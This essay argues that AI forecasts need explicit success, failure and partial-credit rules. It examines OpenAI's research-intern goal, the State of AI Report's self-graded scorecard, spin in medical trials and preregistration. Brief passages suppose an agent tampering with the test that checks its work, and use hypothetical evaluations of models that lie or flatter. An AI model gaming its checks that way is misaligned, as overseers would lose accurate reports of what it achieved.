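The question "Will AI do a researcher's job by 2028?" fails the clairvoyance test. A clairvoyant who could read every log at every laboratory still couldn't answer it, because the wording doesn't specify which researcher is meant, how much supervision the AI may have, or whether it must do the whole job.

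Readers learn very little from a probability attached to such a question. Suppose again that there is a 95% chance that AI speeds researchers up in 2028 and a 20% chance that it runs whole research cycles. Two forecasters who agree on both numbers could still give different answers, one 95% and the other 20%, because they disagree about what "a researcher's job" means. Readers would mistake this for a large disagreement about AI.

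Metaculus gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad question. It suggests asking instead what score the country will get in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050, which a clairvoyant could look up. Because some readers see only the title, the platform's approval checklist also requires that the headline make neither a stronger nor a weaker claim than the criteria beneath it. It would be hard to write matching criteria for the headline "OpenAI builds a research intern," because "intern" suggests a range of abilities that no short definition covers.

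A question can include an exact number and still be ambiguous. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell a dish made of cultured meat for less than $100. Near the end of 2021, it was unclear what counted as "regularly", "selling" or even a "restaurant", and the dispute went to an arbiter, who had to define the terms further.

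Even a question with clear terms can resolve positively in an uninteresting way. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide to technical forecasting questions, calls this problem "trivial pathways". If a forecaster predicts that an AI-written paper will pass peer review, one workshop with low standards can make the prediction true. The guide also warns against terms with many meanings, such as "AGI".

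### Why failure needs its own criterion

A study can fall short of showing that a claim is true without showing that it is false. Suppose the developer in the table tests the claim that training cuts lying by at least 10 percentage points. Here are three results she might get, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Measured reduction in lying | Interval | Verdict on "at least 10 points" |
|---|---|---|
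| 14 points | 11 to 17 | Shown |
| 4 points | −5 to 13 | Not shown, not refuted |
| 4 points | 1 to 7 | Refuted |

The two smaller reductions are the same size, but only the one in the bottom row refutes the claim, because its whole interval is below 10 points. In the middle row, the true effect could still be above 10. The improvement in the bottom row is also statistically significant, so without a failure criterion the developer could present a refuted claim as a success.

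She could therefore write that the claim succeeds if the whole interval is at or above 10 points, and fails if the whole interval is below 10. She must also set the number of questions in advance, because a small study produces a wide interval, and a developer who runs only small studies may never meet the failure criterion.

The same distinction applies to what AI systems can do. If an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) fails all 20 tasks in a test, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, because at that rate it would fail 20 times in a row about one time in twenty (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). The test therefore doesn't show that the agent can't do such tasks, though it does refute the claim that the agent completes half of them, since the chance of 20 straight failures would then be about one in a million.

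Forecasts have the advantage of a deadline. If the predicted event hasn't happened by then, the forecast was wrong. This works well for elections, which happen in public. But detecting a new AI capability may require a test, and the company that made the forecast often decides whether to run one. Without a failure criterion that covers a missing test, the company can say that the capability is "not yet shown" for as long as it likes, and the forecast never counts as wrong.

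OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged in October 2025 that "we may totally fail at this goal," as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reports. But he didn't say what would count as failure. If agents had been finishing one in ten multi-day tasks by September 2026, OpenAI could have called that a miss, an early version of the intern, or a working intern that needed a lot of help.

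### Precise measures and what people care about

A precise criterion can still give the wrong answer. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* includes a question about whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did launch one, but the question resolved as "no" because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came. A clairvoyant could easily have answered "no", because she would have foreseen both the launch and the missing confirmation.

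Precise criteria can give the wrong answer on a technicality, and such cases aren't rare. A comment on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* describes a Kalshi prediction market in which traders lost real money because the detailed rules didn't match the question in the title. The commenter adds that Metaculus questions also sometimes resolve against the plain answer because of what most people consider a technicality. Looser wording would avoid some of these results, but it gives the resolver more discretion, which is dangerous when the resolver also made the forecast. For self-graded claims, strict wording therefore seems better, even if it occasionally gives a wrong answer. Adding a sentence on what the question is meant to find out can help with cases that nobody foresaw.

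Credible news reports are a good proxy for an election result because they almost always match it. Proxies in AI research are less reliable, and a good one can stop being useful before the forecast's deadline. Jakub Pachocki describes an example in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, an April 2026 interview. OpenAI used maths benchmarks to guide its work because it is much easier to tell whether a model has solved a maths problem than whether it has written good software. Its models then reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the company began focusing on whether models were useful in real research. If a 2024 forecast had used Olympiad problems as a proxy for research ability, it would have come true without settling whether AI could do research.

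Measures also change, as METR's popular time horizon measure did. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* defines a time horizon as how long a human expert would need for tasks that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate. An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take an expert eight hours has a 50% time horizon of eight hours. Only 14 of the original test's 170 tasks took eight hours or longer, so it provided little information about agents that were getting good at long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the test to 228 tasks, 31 of which took eight hours or longer. The estimates for existing models changed, mainly because of the new tasks and random noise.

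The revision improved the test, but if someone had already forecast that a model would reach a given time horizon by a certain date, whether that model met the forecast could now depend on which version is used. A forecaster can prevent this dispute by naming the version and saying in advance which measure will replace it if models solve nearly every task or METR stops using it.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

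OpenAI's goal went through at least four public descriptions in eleven months.

| Date | How OpenAI described the intern |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | An "intern-level AI research assistant" that would significantly accelerate human research |
| March 2026 | A system that can take on tasks "that would take a person a few days" |
| April 2026 | Differs from a full researcher in how long it works mostly autonomously and how specific its tasks must be |
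| 6 September 2026 | Carries out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days |

The October wording comes from a livestream. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes Altman, who said only that "we think it is plausible" to have the assistant by September. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* reports Pachocki's promise of faster research. The March wording is also Pachocki's, from an interview covered in The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*. In April, an interviewer asked Pachocki how he would know that OpenAI had reached this goal. He named the two differences in the table but gave no threshold for either.

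The goal's name and date never changed, and the task length stayed at "a few days" from March on. In September OpenAI added that the tasks must be well-defined and that a human would direct the work. Both additions make the goal easier, as does the word "including", since only some of the tasks now have to take a few days. Replacing "a person" with "a skilled researcher" made the goal harder, because a skilled researcher gets more done in the same few days. The definition no longer includes the promise to accelerate research significantly, although OpenAI did present evidence that research was speeding up.

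OpenAI never stated a success rate, so a system that "can" carry out multi-day tasks might finish one in fifty or forty-five in fifty. It also never said how much direction a human may give before the work becomes the human's own.

#### The evidence

The figure that drew the most attention was 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, as of mid-August. As Jungco (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, it measures how long agents run: 24.8 hours for every eight-hour human day, spread over many agents working in parallel. An agent that runs for eight hours without making progress still adds a full workday to the total. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, therefore misread the figure in reporting it as more than three days of "research output" for each day that human researchers work.

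Success on real tasks is much closer to what the definition describes. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks its researchers gave them, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July. However, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The text gives no success rate for tasks that take several days, although those are the ones the definition specifies.

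These success rates also leave out tasks that the classifier labeled uncertain. How much this matters depends on how many there were. If agents clearly succeeded at 30 of 100 tasks, clearly failed at 30, and the other 40 were uncertain, the reported rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

In November OpenAI published an update with a revised method. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human intervention completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. The rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A laboratory could therefore raise its overall rate by giving agents more monitoring and less of this coding. OpenAI cautions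 that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better agents may explain only part of the rise.

#### OpenAI's case

OpenAI can reasonably defend its definition. Five months before the verdict, Pachocki had said that he didn't expect anyone to be able to tell a system to "go solve alignment" that year, and that he expected it to work on specific technical ideas, so "well-defined" wasn't added late to rescue a failing goal. The word "intern" also ordinarily implies human direction, and human interns need correcting too.

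OpenAI also published facts that weaken its claim. It reported the interventions, called its measurements preliminary, and said that experiments per researcher had risen while its computing power was growing. It acknowledged that high-level planning was still a minimal part of what agents did. The goal began as an internal research target, which serves a different purpose from a forecasting question. In October 2025, OpenAI may not have known which tasks would be worth measuring a year later.

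Gear Live (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. That would matter less if the definition had left OpenAI little to decide, but it specified no success rate, which left open the main question of how often success was required.

The word "intern" in OpenAI's goal fits more than one reading. OpenAI very probably met the goal if the word means, on the loosest reading, that agents can complete some multi-day tasks while a person steers them. It very probably didn't if the word means, more strictly, that agents complete most such tasks alone. In October, a month after the deadline, agents were finishing only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided, and they did worse on those than on shorter ones.

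### The intern as a question that someone could settle

OpenAI could have published something like this in October 2025:

*By 30 September 2026, 23:59 UTC, will one AI system at OpenAI complete at least 50 of 100 randomly chosen research tasks, each of which would take a skilled researcher two to five working days, with at most one human intervention per task?*

The question needs some rules to go with it.

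1. **Task sample.** In July 2026, researchers list tasks from their own work before trying any of them on an agent. Each task has written instructions of at most one page and a stated way to tell when it is finished. Two other researchers estimate how long it would take. OpenAI draws the 100 tasks at random from those with an average estimate of two to five days.
2. **System and budget.** OpenAI chooses one model and its agent software before the draw and doesn't change them during the test. The system may launch as many subagents as it likes, but may spend no more than $5,000 per task at list prices.
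3. **Interventions.** Any message that corrects the agent or supplies part of the solution counts. Restarting a crashed machine doesn't. If a task needs a second intervention, the agent has failed it.
4. **Success and failure.** The forecast succeeds at 50 or more completed tasks and fails at 25 or fewer. A separate rule for partial fulfilment covers the results in between.
5. **Edge cases.** A task with an uncertain outcome counts as failed, and so does one where the agent tampered with the finishing test. If OpenAI doesn't run the test by the deadline, the forecast fails.
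6. **Evidence.** OpenAI publishes a table with the type, estimated length, cost, interventions and outcome of every task. Someone other than the researcher who set a task judges the result.

Listing the tasks before anyone tries an agent on them prevents selection bias. Researchers learn which tasks agents do well and delegate those, so the success rate on delegated tasks can rise even if the agents stay the same. The rule about a missing test is harsh, but OpenAI controls whether the test happens, and a softer rule would reward it for not running the test.

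The number of tasks matters because luck has more influence on a small sample. A system with a true success rate of 40% would reach a 50% threshold about 24% of the time on 20 tasks, but only about 3% of the time on 100. A system with a true rate of 60% would pass the 100-task test about 98% of the time. Systems very close to the threshold would still pass only about half the time at any practical sample size, which is one reason to leave a gap between the criteria for success and failure.

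The 50% threshold, the one intervention and the $5,000 are all choices. Someone who wants an intern they can leave alone for a week might demand 80%. Giving some of the tasks to human interns would also help, because nobody knows how many they would finish with one correction each. Most importantly, OpenAI would have had to make these choices before it knew which ones would suit it.

Cost is a weak objection, because the computing bill would be at most $500,000. By OpenAI's figures, a researcher at the 90th percentile of agent use was spending more than $7,000 a day in August, so about 70 such researchers would spend that much in one day. Preparing and judging the tasks would take staff time, but the researchers would be writing up work they needed done anyway.

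OpenAI's published figures can't settle this question. The November success rates cover shorter tasks that researchers chose to delegate, with no interventions allowed. If the 35% rate held for multi-day tasks with one correction allowed, the result would fall between the two thresholds, and OpenAI would have had to report neither success nor failure.

### The automated researcher of March 2028

OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but the meaning of that goal has already changed. In October 2025, Pachocki described "a system capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects" (quoted in Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing "a significant fraction of our research" alongside OpenAI's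 own staff.

The first description concerns how independently the agents work, and the second concerns how much of the work they do. A laboratory could hand half of its research to agents in small pieces without having any system that can run a project alone. It could also have a system that runs projects alone but is too expensive to use for more than 2% of the work.

"Significant fraction" may also be easy to meet. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude led a task if it completed most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision. If 26% is a significant fraction, a rival met the June version of the goal about a year and a half early.

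Each description needs its own question. For independence, the question could be whether a single AI system will complete at least 12 of 20 research projects by 31 March 2028, where each project would take a skilled researcher three months. The system would get only a one-page goal and a fixed budget, and no human could correct it along the way. A project counts as complete if blinded assessors rate the result at least as highly as a skilled researcher's work on the same goal. Completing four or fewer projects would count as failure.

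With only 20 projects, a threshold of 10 would let a system with a true success rate of 40% pass nearly a quarter of the time. Requiring 12 would reduce that to about 6%. The human comparison would take five researcher-years, so OpenAI might prefer to compare the AI's work with projects that its staff have already finished but not published. It would then have to make sure the system hadn't seen them.

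For quantity, the question could be whether AI systems will lead at least half of OpenAI's research work in March 2028, with each task weighted by the time a person would need. A share under 20% would count as failure. Agents can run thousands of experiments that nobody would have asked a person to do, and under this weighting each one would add human-equivalent hours to AI's share. The criterion should therefore count only tasks that OpenAI would otherwise have assigned to a person. People should also check a random sample of the ratings, since Anthropic's estimate relies partly on ratings by Claude itself.

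Neither question measures whether AI research is getting faster, which is what many people want to know. METR has tried to measure this at Anthropic. The Rundown AI reports that METR found benchmark scores on clearly defined tasks improving at 1.9 times their historical rate (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. METR had no controlled experiment to confirm this, and Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence. A criterion for speed would have to state how much of the acceleration must come from AI, because buying more computing power also speeds up a laboratory's research.

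## Criteria for partial fulfilment

In the sample question about OpenAI's research intern, the forecast succeeds if the system completes at least 50 of 100 tasks and fails if it completes 25 or fewer, but there is no rule for results in between, such as 35. Unless someone writes one in advance, the person who made the claim can decide afterwards how much credit it deserves.

### Four ways to be partly right

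A claim can fall short of its success criterion in at least four ways. The table applies them to the intern, which had to finish the tasks by 30 September 2026 for at most $5,000 per task.

| Kind of partial fulfilment | Example |
|---|---|
| Some components met | The system completes 55 tasks, but they cost $9,000 each |
| Lower degree reached | It completes 35 tasks and meets every other condition |
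| Result late | It completes 52 tasks, in January 2027 |
| Narrower setting | It completes 60 tasks, but they all involve monitoring training runs |

A scorecard that marks all four rows "partial" hides the different lessons they offer someone planning around this technology. The cost problem may go away as computing gets cheaper. The late result shows that the forecaster predicted the right capability but misjudged the pace. The narrow result is the least reassuring, because a system that monitors training runs well may do much worse at other research, as OpenAI's own agents did.

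More informative verdicts are possible. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) checked the early predictions of its own scenario, AI 2027, and put progress on quantitative measures at roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

Alignment claims can fall short in the same ways. For example, a training method might make a small model more honest but have no effect on a large one. The method has then worked in a narrower setting than claimed, and the large model is probably the one people care about.

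### Checklists, levels and fractions

A component checklist splits a claim into parts that a grader can tick off separately. Air Street Capital's *State of AI Report*, an annual survey by a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, nearly provided one. Each edition closes with about ten forecasts, which the next edition grades. A 2025 forecast was that AI agents would make a meaningful scientific discovery "end-to-end". Before grading it, the firm explained in the report's *Can AI Agents Make Scientific Discoveries?* that the AI would have to drive the hypothesis, the experiment, the analysis and the paper. A human could choose the broad field and provide access to a laboratory, but couldn't supply the central idea.

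The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* justifies the partial verdict by naming three AI systems with reported discoveries and adding that people didn't broadly agree on their significance. It doesn't assess each component separately, so readers can't tell whether a human supplied the central idea in any of the three cases. A checklist should also mark which components are essential, because otherwise an agent that writes up a worthless experiment could satisfy three of the four.

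Ordered levels work better when one result is clearly a step towards another. One 2025 forecast was that President Trump would issue an executive order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. He signed an order against state AI laws that December. The State of AI Report's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* then set out three levels for judging the forecast. A Supreme Court ruling against the order would be a hit, lower-court injunctions alone would point to partial fulfilment, and a failure of the cases to reach the Supreme Court in time would be a miss.

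These levels are clear enough for an outsider to apply. But the firm eventually graded the forecast as partial, citing the order and the lack of a Supreme Court ruling but no injunction. Unless there was an injunction the graders left out, the forecast should have counted as a miss.

The verdict also caused trouble for people betting on the forecast. Manifold's prediction market *SOAI#10* was to resolve to yes or no according to the firm's own grade, and its rules didn't cover a grade of "partial". Traders at one point put the chance of a yes at 82%.

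With fractional credit, a partly fulfilled claim earns some share of a point. The usual share is a half, which treats 26 completed tasks the same as 49. A sliding scale avoids this. For results between the two thresholds in the intern question, it could be:

credit = (tasks completed − 25) ÷ 25

If credit rises linearly from 0 at 25 tasks to 1 at 50, a system that completes 35 tasks would score 0.4 and one that completes 49 would score 0.96. Each task adds 0.04, so a grader gains little by being lenient about one of them. With a flat half point for 26 to 49 tasks, the 26th and 50th tasks would each add 0.5.

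A sliding scale suits results that fall short of the specified level. It can also handle late results, for example by deducting a tenth of a point per month. It is less suitable when a component is missing. For example, if a human had the idea behind a discovery, there is no natural way to decide what fraction of the discovery the AI made.

### Medicine's fixed order of tests

Clinical trials often use a stricter rule for claims about several outcomes. Before the trial, the investigators rank the outcomes, with the primary outcome first. They then test each in that order at the full 5% level and stop at the first one that fails. Any outcome further down the list is treated as exploratory, however strong the result.

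Suppose two developers each test an honesty method on four outcomes in the same order. The table gives the p-value for each outcome, the chance that a useless method would produce a result at least this good. A value below 0.05 passes.

| Order | Outcome | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (primary) | Lies less | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 2 | Admits more mistakes | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 3 | Keeps a correct answer when the user objects | 0.20 | 0.03 |
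| 4 | Flatters less | 0.004 | 0.004 |

The developer of method A can claim the first two improvements. She has to stop at the third, so she can't claim that the model flatters less, although that is her strongest result. The developer of method B can't claim any improvement, even though three of his four p-values are below 0.05, because the primary outcome failed and the secondary outcomes can't make up for that.

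This rule keeps the chance of making any false claim at 5% or less, however long the list. A developer makes a false claim only if the method passes on an outcome it doesn't improve. The first such outcome on the list has only a 5% chance of passing by luck, and if it fails, testing stops. Without the rule, a useless method tested on four independent outcomes has a 19% chance of at least one lucky pass.

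The Bonferroni correction gives the same protection by lowering the threshold, to 0.0125 for four tests. With this threshold, method A would keep only its claim about flattery and lose the one about lying, while method B would keep its claims about mistakes and flattery. The fixed order therefore makes it easier to support a claim about the outcome that the developer put first and harder to support claims about the rest, which is reasonable if the claim is about the primary outcome.

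The rule can lead people to overlook a real discovery. Method B probably does make the model admit more mistakes, since the p-value is 0.001. Its developer can still publish that as an exploratory finding and test it separately. But he said he would judge the method on lying, so he shouldn't announce that it makes models more honest because they admit more mistakes.

### What people do with a failed result

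In *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (2010), Isabelle Boutron and colleagues examined 72 medical trials whose primary outcome was not significant. They looked for *spin*, meaning reporting that stresses the treatment's benefits despite that result or distracts readers from it, whatever the motive. More than half of the trial reports had spin in their conclusions, according to MinnPost (2010).

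Later reviewers found much the same in other specialties. Hamdan, Niewchas and colleagues (2025), in *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts*, found spin in 35 of 66 allergy and immunology trials (53%). *Spin in Randomized Controlled Trials in Obstetrics and Gynecology* reports it in 31 of 59 trials (also 53%) from the field's five highest-impact journals. *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* reports it in 40 of 51 (78%). *Spin in dental publications*, a review of studies across dentistry, gives a range of 30% to 86%. One reason estimates vary so much may be that deciding what counts as spin takes judgement.

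These figures alone don't show that a failed primary outcome leads to spin, since researchers might exaggerate just as often when a trial succeeds. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* found spin in 14 of 22 trials with a nonsignificant primary outcome (64%) and in 9 of 46 with a significant one (20%). The gap remained after adjustment for trial phase, funding and the journal's impact factor.

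The fixed order of tests rules out some of this spin. In the paediatric dentistry trials, 8 of the 51 abstracts stressed a significant secondary outcome in their results. Another 10 stressed one significant primary outcome or time point and played down the others. Spin can also change the question a trial was meant to answer. A pilot trial is meant to test whether a larger trial is feasible, but *Spin reporting is common in pilot and feasibility trials* found that 89 of 147 reports on hip and knee replacement (61%) gave statistical significance priority over feasibility.

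Registration doesn't seem to prevent spin. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* examined 78 acupuncture trials with nonsignificant primary outcomes. Spin appeared in 13 of the 27 trials registered in advance (48%) and in 17 of the 26 never registered (65%). With so few trials, chance could easily explain the difference. Even if the difference is real, nearly half of the trials that had publicly named their primary outcome in advance still spun the result. One trial of acupuncture for fibromyalgia found no significant difference in pain between real and sham needling, and its investigators concluded that the treatment's efficacy seemed underestimated.

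Spin also affects experts' judgment. The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* describes an experiment in which Boutron and colleagues randomly assigned 300 clinicians with research experience to read cancer trial abstracts with or without spin. Those who read the abstracts with spin rated the treatments as more beneficial.

Forecasters have similar habits. Philip Tetlock collected predictions from political experts for about two decades, and *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes how they explained their misses. Some said they had been almost right. Experts who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power, for example, could point to the 1991 coup, which they thought had nearly succeeded. Others said that only their timing was off, for instance that Quebec would still leave Canada eventually. Tetlock called such explanations belief-system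 defences, because they let experts keep the theory that had produced the bad forecast.

The excuses "almost right" and "only the timing was off" can each be true, but experts used them selectively, and those whose forecasts came true seldom said that they had almost been wrong. These excuses also correspond to two of the four kinds of partial fulfilment, a lower degree and a late result. A scorecard that gives credit for these kinds without a rule lets experts earn points by making the excuses.

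### The State of AI Report's 69 forecasts

The State of AI Report has one of the longest public records of self-graded AI forecasts. Its accuracy page lists 69 graded forecasts made between 2018 and 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The success rate is 48% if partials count as misses and 67% if they count as hits.

| A partial counts as | All 69 forecasts | The ten from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
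| A miss | 48% | 20% |
| Half a hit | 57% | 45% |
| A hit | 67% | 70% |

The effect is largest for the 2025 forecasts, which produced two hits, five partials and three misses. They were the worst set so far if only hits count, and the second worst with half credit for partials. If partials count as hits, they tied with the two previous sets. The firm publishes both the strict rate and the half-credit rate, so readers can see how much the score depends on the partials.

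#### The published rules

The firm's rules are better than most. Every forecast is supposed to have a named event, a threshold and a deadline, and every verdict comes with a one-line justification. The firm also promises never to edit a forecast or quietly revise a verdict. Metaculus' *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true* (2020) resolved at five in October 2021, and the current scorecard still shows five hits for that year, which supports the promise about verdicts. The firm has edited at least one forecast, which the scorecard discloses. The 2024 edition broadened a forecast about an AI company acquiring a chip maker to "acquires or builds", and the forecast then counted as a hit.

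The rules define a partial as a forecast that was "directionally right but failed a specific condition". They give three examples: predicting the right event but the wrong size, predicting the right trend but the wrong actor, and predicting that a threshold would be crossed when it was only approached. If an event happens after the predicted date, the forecast is supposed to count as a miss, because a forecast must be able to be wrong about timing.

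The graders haven't applied these rules consistently.

| Kind | Forecast | Result when graded | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower degree | Google's quantum breakthrough leads to at least five startups in quantum machine learning | About four | Partial |
| Lower degree | Small image models match a record accuracy of 90.88% with a tenth of the parameters | 89.53%, with about a fifth | Hit |
| Late | A group spends over $1 billion training one model | "Not quite yet" | Miss |
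| Late | An AI media company comes under investigation for misuse in the 2024 US election | "Not yet, but there's still time" | Partial |
| Narrower setting | A Chinese laboratory overtakes US ones on a major leaderboard | First place on one board, for web development | Hit |

The leaderboard verdict is defensible, since the forecast required only one major leaderboard. The firm had no good grounds for its image-model verdict, because the model fell short on both accuracy and size. Other mistakes went against the firm. For example, it counted a forecast about Apple's on-device AI as a miss, but described it as the right trend with "the wrong protagonist", which nearly repeats one of its own examples of partial fulfilment.

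#### A disputed partial

One of the 2025 partial grades conflicts with the firm's own published standard. The forecast was that a cyberattack using deepfakes or AI agents would trigger the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the UN. The State of AI Report's *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident?*, written before the grading, required an urgent session called in response to a specific attack. The firm wrote that a scheduled debate "does not clear the bar" and noted that the UN Security Council had already held one in September 2025, the month before the forecast came out.

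The UN Security Council discussed AI again on 23 September 2026. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes a themed meeting on the sidelines of the General Assembly, and The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face execs to brief UNSC on AI dangers, capabilities* had announced the speakers beforehand. About two weeks later, the graders marked the forecast as partially fulfilled. They noted that the Council had discussed AI risks, but not in an emergency debate triggered by an attack.

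There is a case for counting the forecast as partly fulfilled. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign in which its model did 80% to 90% of the work, so an attack by AI agents had taken place. At the Council meeting, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio warned about the behaviour of AI agents. The forecast was "directionally right" in that governments were taking AI security more seriously.

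But the attack hadn't triggered the debate, and the debate wasn't an emergency one. The forecast was risky because it predicted both. The Security Council had already held a scheduled debate on AI when the firm made its prediction, so another one a year later is very little evidence of foresight, and the forecast should have been judged a miss.

The forecast about opposition to data centres was graded too early. It concerned the US elections of November 2026, but the firm published its verdict on 8 October. It chose "partial" because the effect on the results was still unknown, but "pending" would have been more accurate. The State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* nevertheless lists the forecast among the successes, with a note that its grade was partial. The firm could have been more generous, because it had said in the State of AI Report's *AI Infrastructure Is Becoming Local Politics*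 that a campaign debate or a candidate's platform could be enough evidence for a hit if it showed that a data centre had materially shaped a race.

#### How much the disputed verdicts matter

Regrading the clearest conflicts changes six grades. The image-model forecast becomes a partial, and so does a forecast about game-playing agents surpassing humans, which the graders called a hit because two systems "make progress in this direction". The Apple forecast changes from a miss to a partial. The partials for the UN debate, the executive order and the election investigation become misses. The new totals are 31 hits, 13 partials and 25 misses, for a success rate of 45% if only hits count, 54% if partials get half credit and 64% if partials count as hits.

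Each rate falls by about three percentage points. The amount of credit given for partial fulfilment changes the rate by 19 points, so it matters much more than any of the disputed verdicts. Someone could make this record look better by changing only the counting rule.

### Whether to give partial credit

The case for partial credit is that strict grading loses information, such as the difference between a system that completes 49 tasks and one that completes none. Strict grading also discourages detailed forecasts, because every added condition is another way to fail. If the firm had predicted only that Trump would issue an order against state AI laws, its forecast would have been graded fully correct. It got a worse grade because its forecast also included the Supreme Court.

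The same forecast shows how partial credit can reward padding. Suppose the order had an 80% chance of happening and the Supreme Court had a 5% chance of striking it down in time if it did. The full forecast then had a 4% chance of coming true. If the order alone earns half a point, the expected score is:

0.04 × 1 + 0.76 × 0.5 = 0.42

If a two-part forecast earns half a point when only one part comes true, a forecaster can attach a likely event to a very unlikely one, look bold, and still expect almost half a point. Grading each part as a separate forecast is better because it rewards detail without rewarding padding. It also removes most of the need for partial credit when a claim has several components.

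Graders may also give half a point to a narrow miss, but they rarely take half a point away from a narrow hit, just as Tetlock's experts rarely admitted to being almost wrong. A sliding scale can correct this if full credit starts somewhat above the threshold, so that a system that barely completes 50 tasks earns a little less than one that completes 70.

On balance, partial verdicts are worth having as descriptions, but they should earn credit only under a rule that predates the result. The strict rate should come first in any summary, because it leaves the least to the grader's discretion. Someone who wants to award partial credit should settle these points in advance:

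1. **Value.** What a partial is worth, and whether the credit is flat or sliding.
2. **Components.** Which parts of the claim are essential, so that missing one of them means failure. Parts that could come true separately should be separate claims.
3. **Levels.** A written description of the lowest result that earns any credit. It must go beyond what had already happened when the claim was made.
4. **Lateness.** How long the grace period is, if there is one, and how much credit a late result loses. If the grading date comes before the event, the verdict is "pending".
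5. **Scope.** Which models, tasks or places the result must cover, and whether success in only some of them earns anything.
6. **Order.** For a study with several outcomes, the sequence of tests and the point at which testing stops.
7. **Label.** Every partial verdict names its kind, such as "late" or "narrower setting", and the scorecard gives the number of hits, partials and misses next to any combined rate.

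## How detailed a registration must be to work

Rules for partial credit bind a developer only if she can't quietly change them after seeing the results. Registration is the usual safeguard, but it can mean anything from filling in a short web form to submitting a complete plan that reviewers critique before the researcher collects any data. Comparisons from economics, psychology and medicine suggest that the short form does very little.

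### Three strengths of registration

| | Time-stamped entry | Pre-analysis plan | Registered Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the researcher fixes | That the study exists, its dates and a rough list of outcomes | Measures, exclusions, tests and decision rules | The same, plus the research question and the case for asking it |
| Who checks it | Usually nobody | Any reader willing to compare the plan with the paper | Reviewers and an editor, before the data and again afterwards |
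| What it can stop | Hiding a whole study that failed | Choosing the analysis after seeing the results | Both of these, and journals rejecting papers for dull results |

The developer who measures 12 outcomes for a training method that does nothing has a 46% chance that at least one will pass by luck. If she registers only that she will study "effects on honesty", she can still report whichever outcome passed. Her chance of a false success falls to 5% if her plan names one benchmark, a threshold and a rule for evasive answers, provided that she follows the plan or somebody notices when she doesn't.

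A plan can't make anyone publish a failure, though. If twenty developers each follow a strict plan to test a useless method, about one will get a positive result by luck, and readers may hear only about that one.

Registered Reports split peer review into two stages. The researcher first submits her question, methods and planned analysis, and reviewers can ask for changes before she runs the study. If the editor accepts the plan, the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the results, as long as she follows the plan. Once she has the results, reviewers check that she did so and that her conclusions fit the evidence. They can't reopen the design or reject the paper because the results disappoint them. She can add unplanned analyses if she labels them. The *European Journal of Parapsychology* tried this format in 1976, psychology journals revived it in 2013, and by 2022 over 300 journals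 offered it.

Evidence on preregistration is easy to misread because researchers in different fields use the word differently. Psychologists usually mean a plan, while economists often mean an entry in a registry, whether or not it includes a plan.

### What 15,992 test results reveal

The American Economic Association's registry requires a few basic fields and lets researchers attach a pre-analysis plan. About half do, so the two groups can be compared. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomised trials, published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. For 83 of the articles, the researchers had registered the trial before it ended, and 44 of those registrations included a plan.

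The team was looking for *p-hacking*, which means adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result. They converted each result into a z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of how much the estimate would vary by chance). A result is significant at the 5% level if z is at least 1.96. That threshold is a convention, so without p-hacking the number of results should change smoothly around it, with slightly more just below than just above because large values are rarer than small ones.

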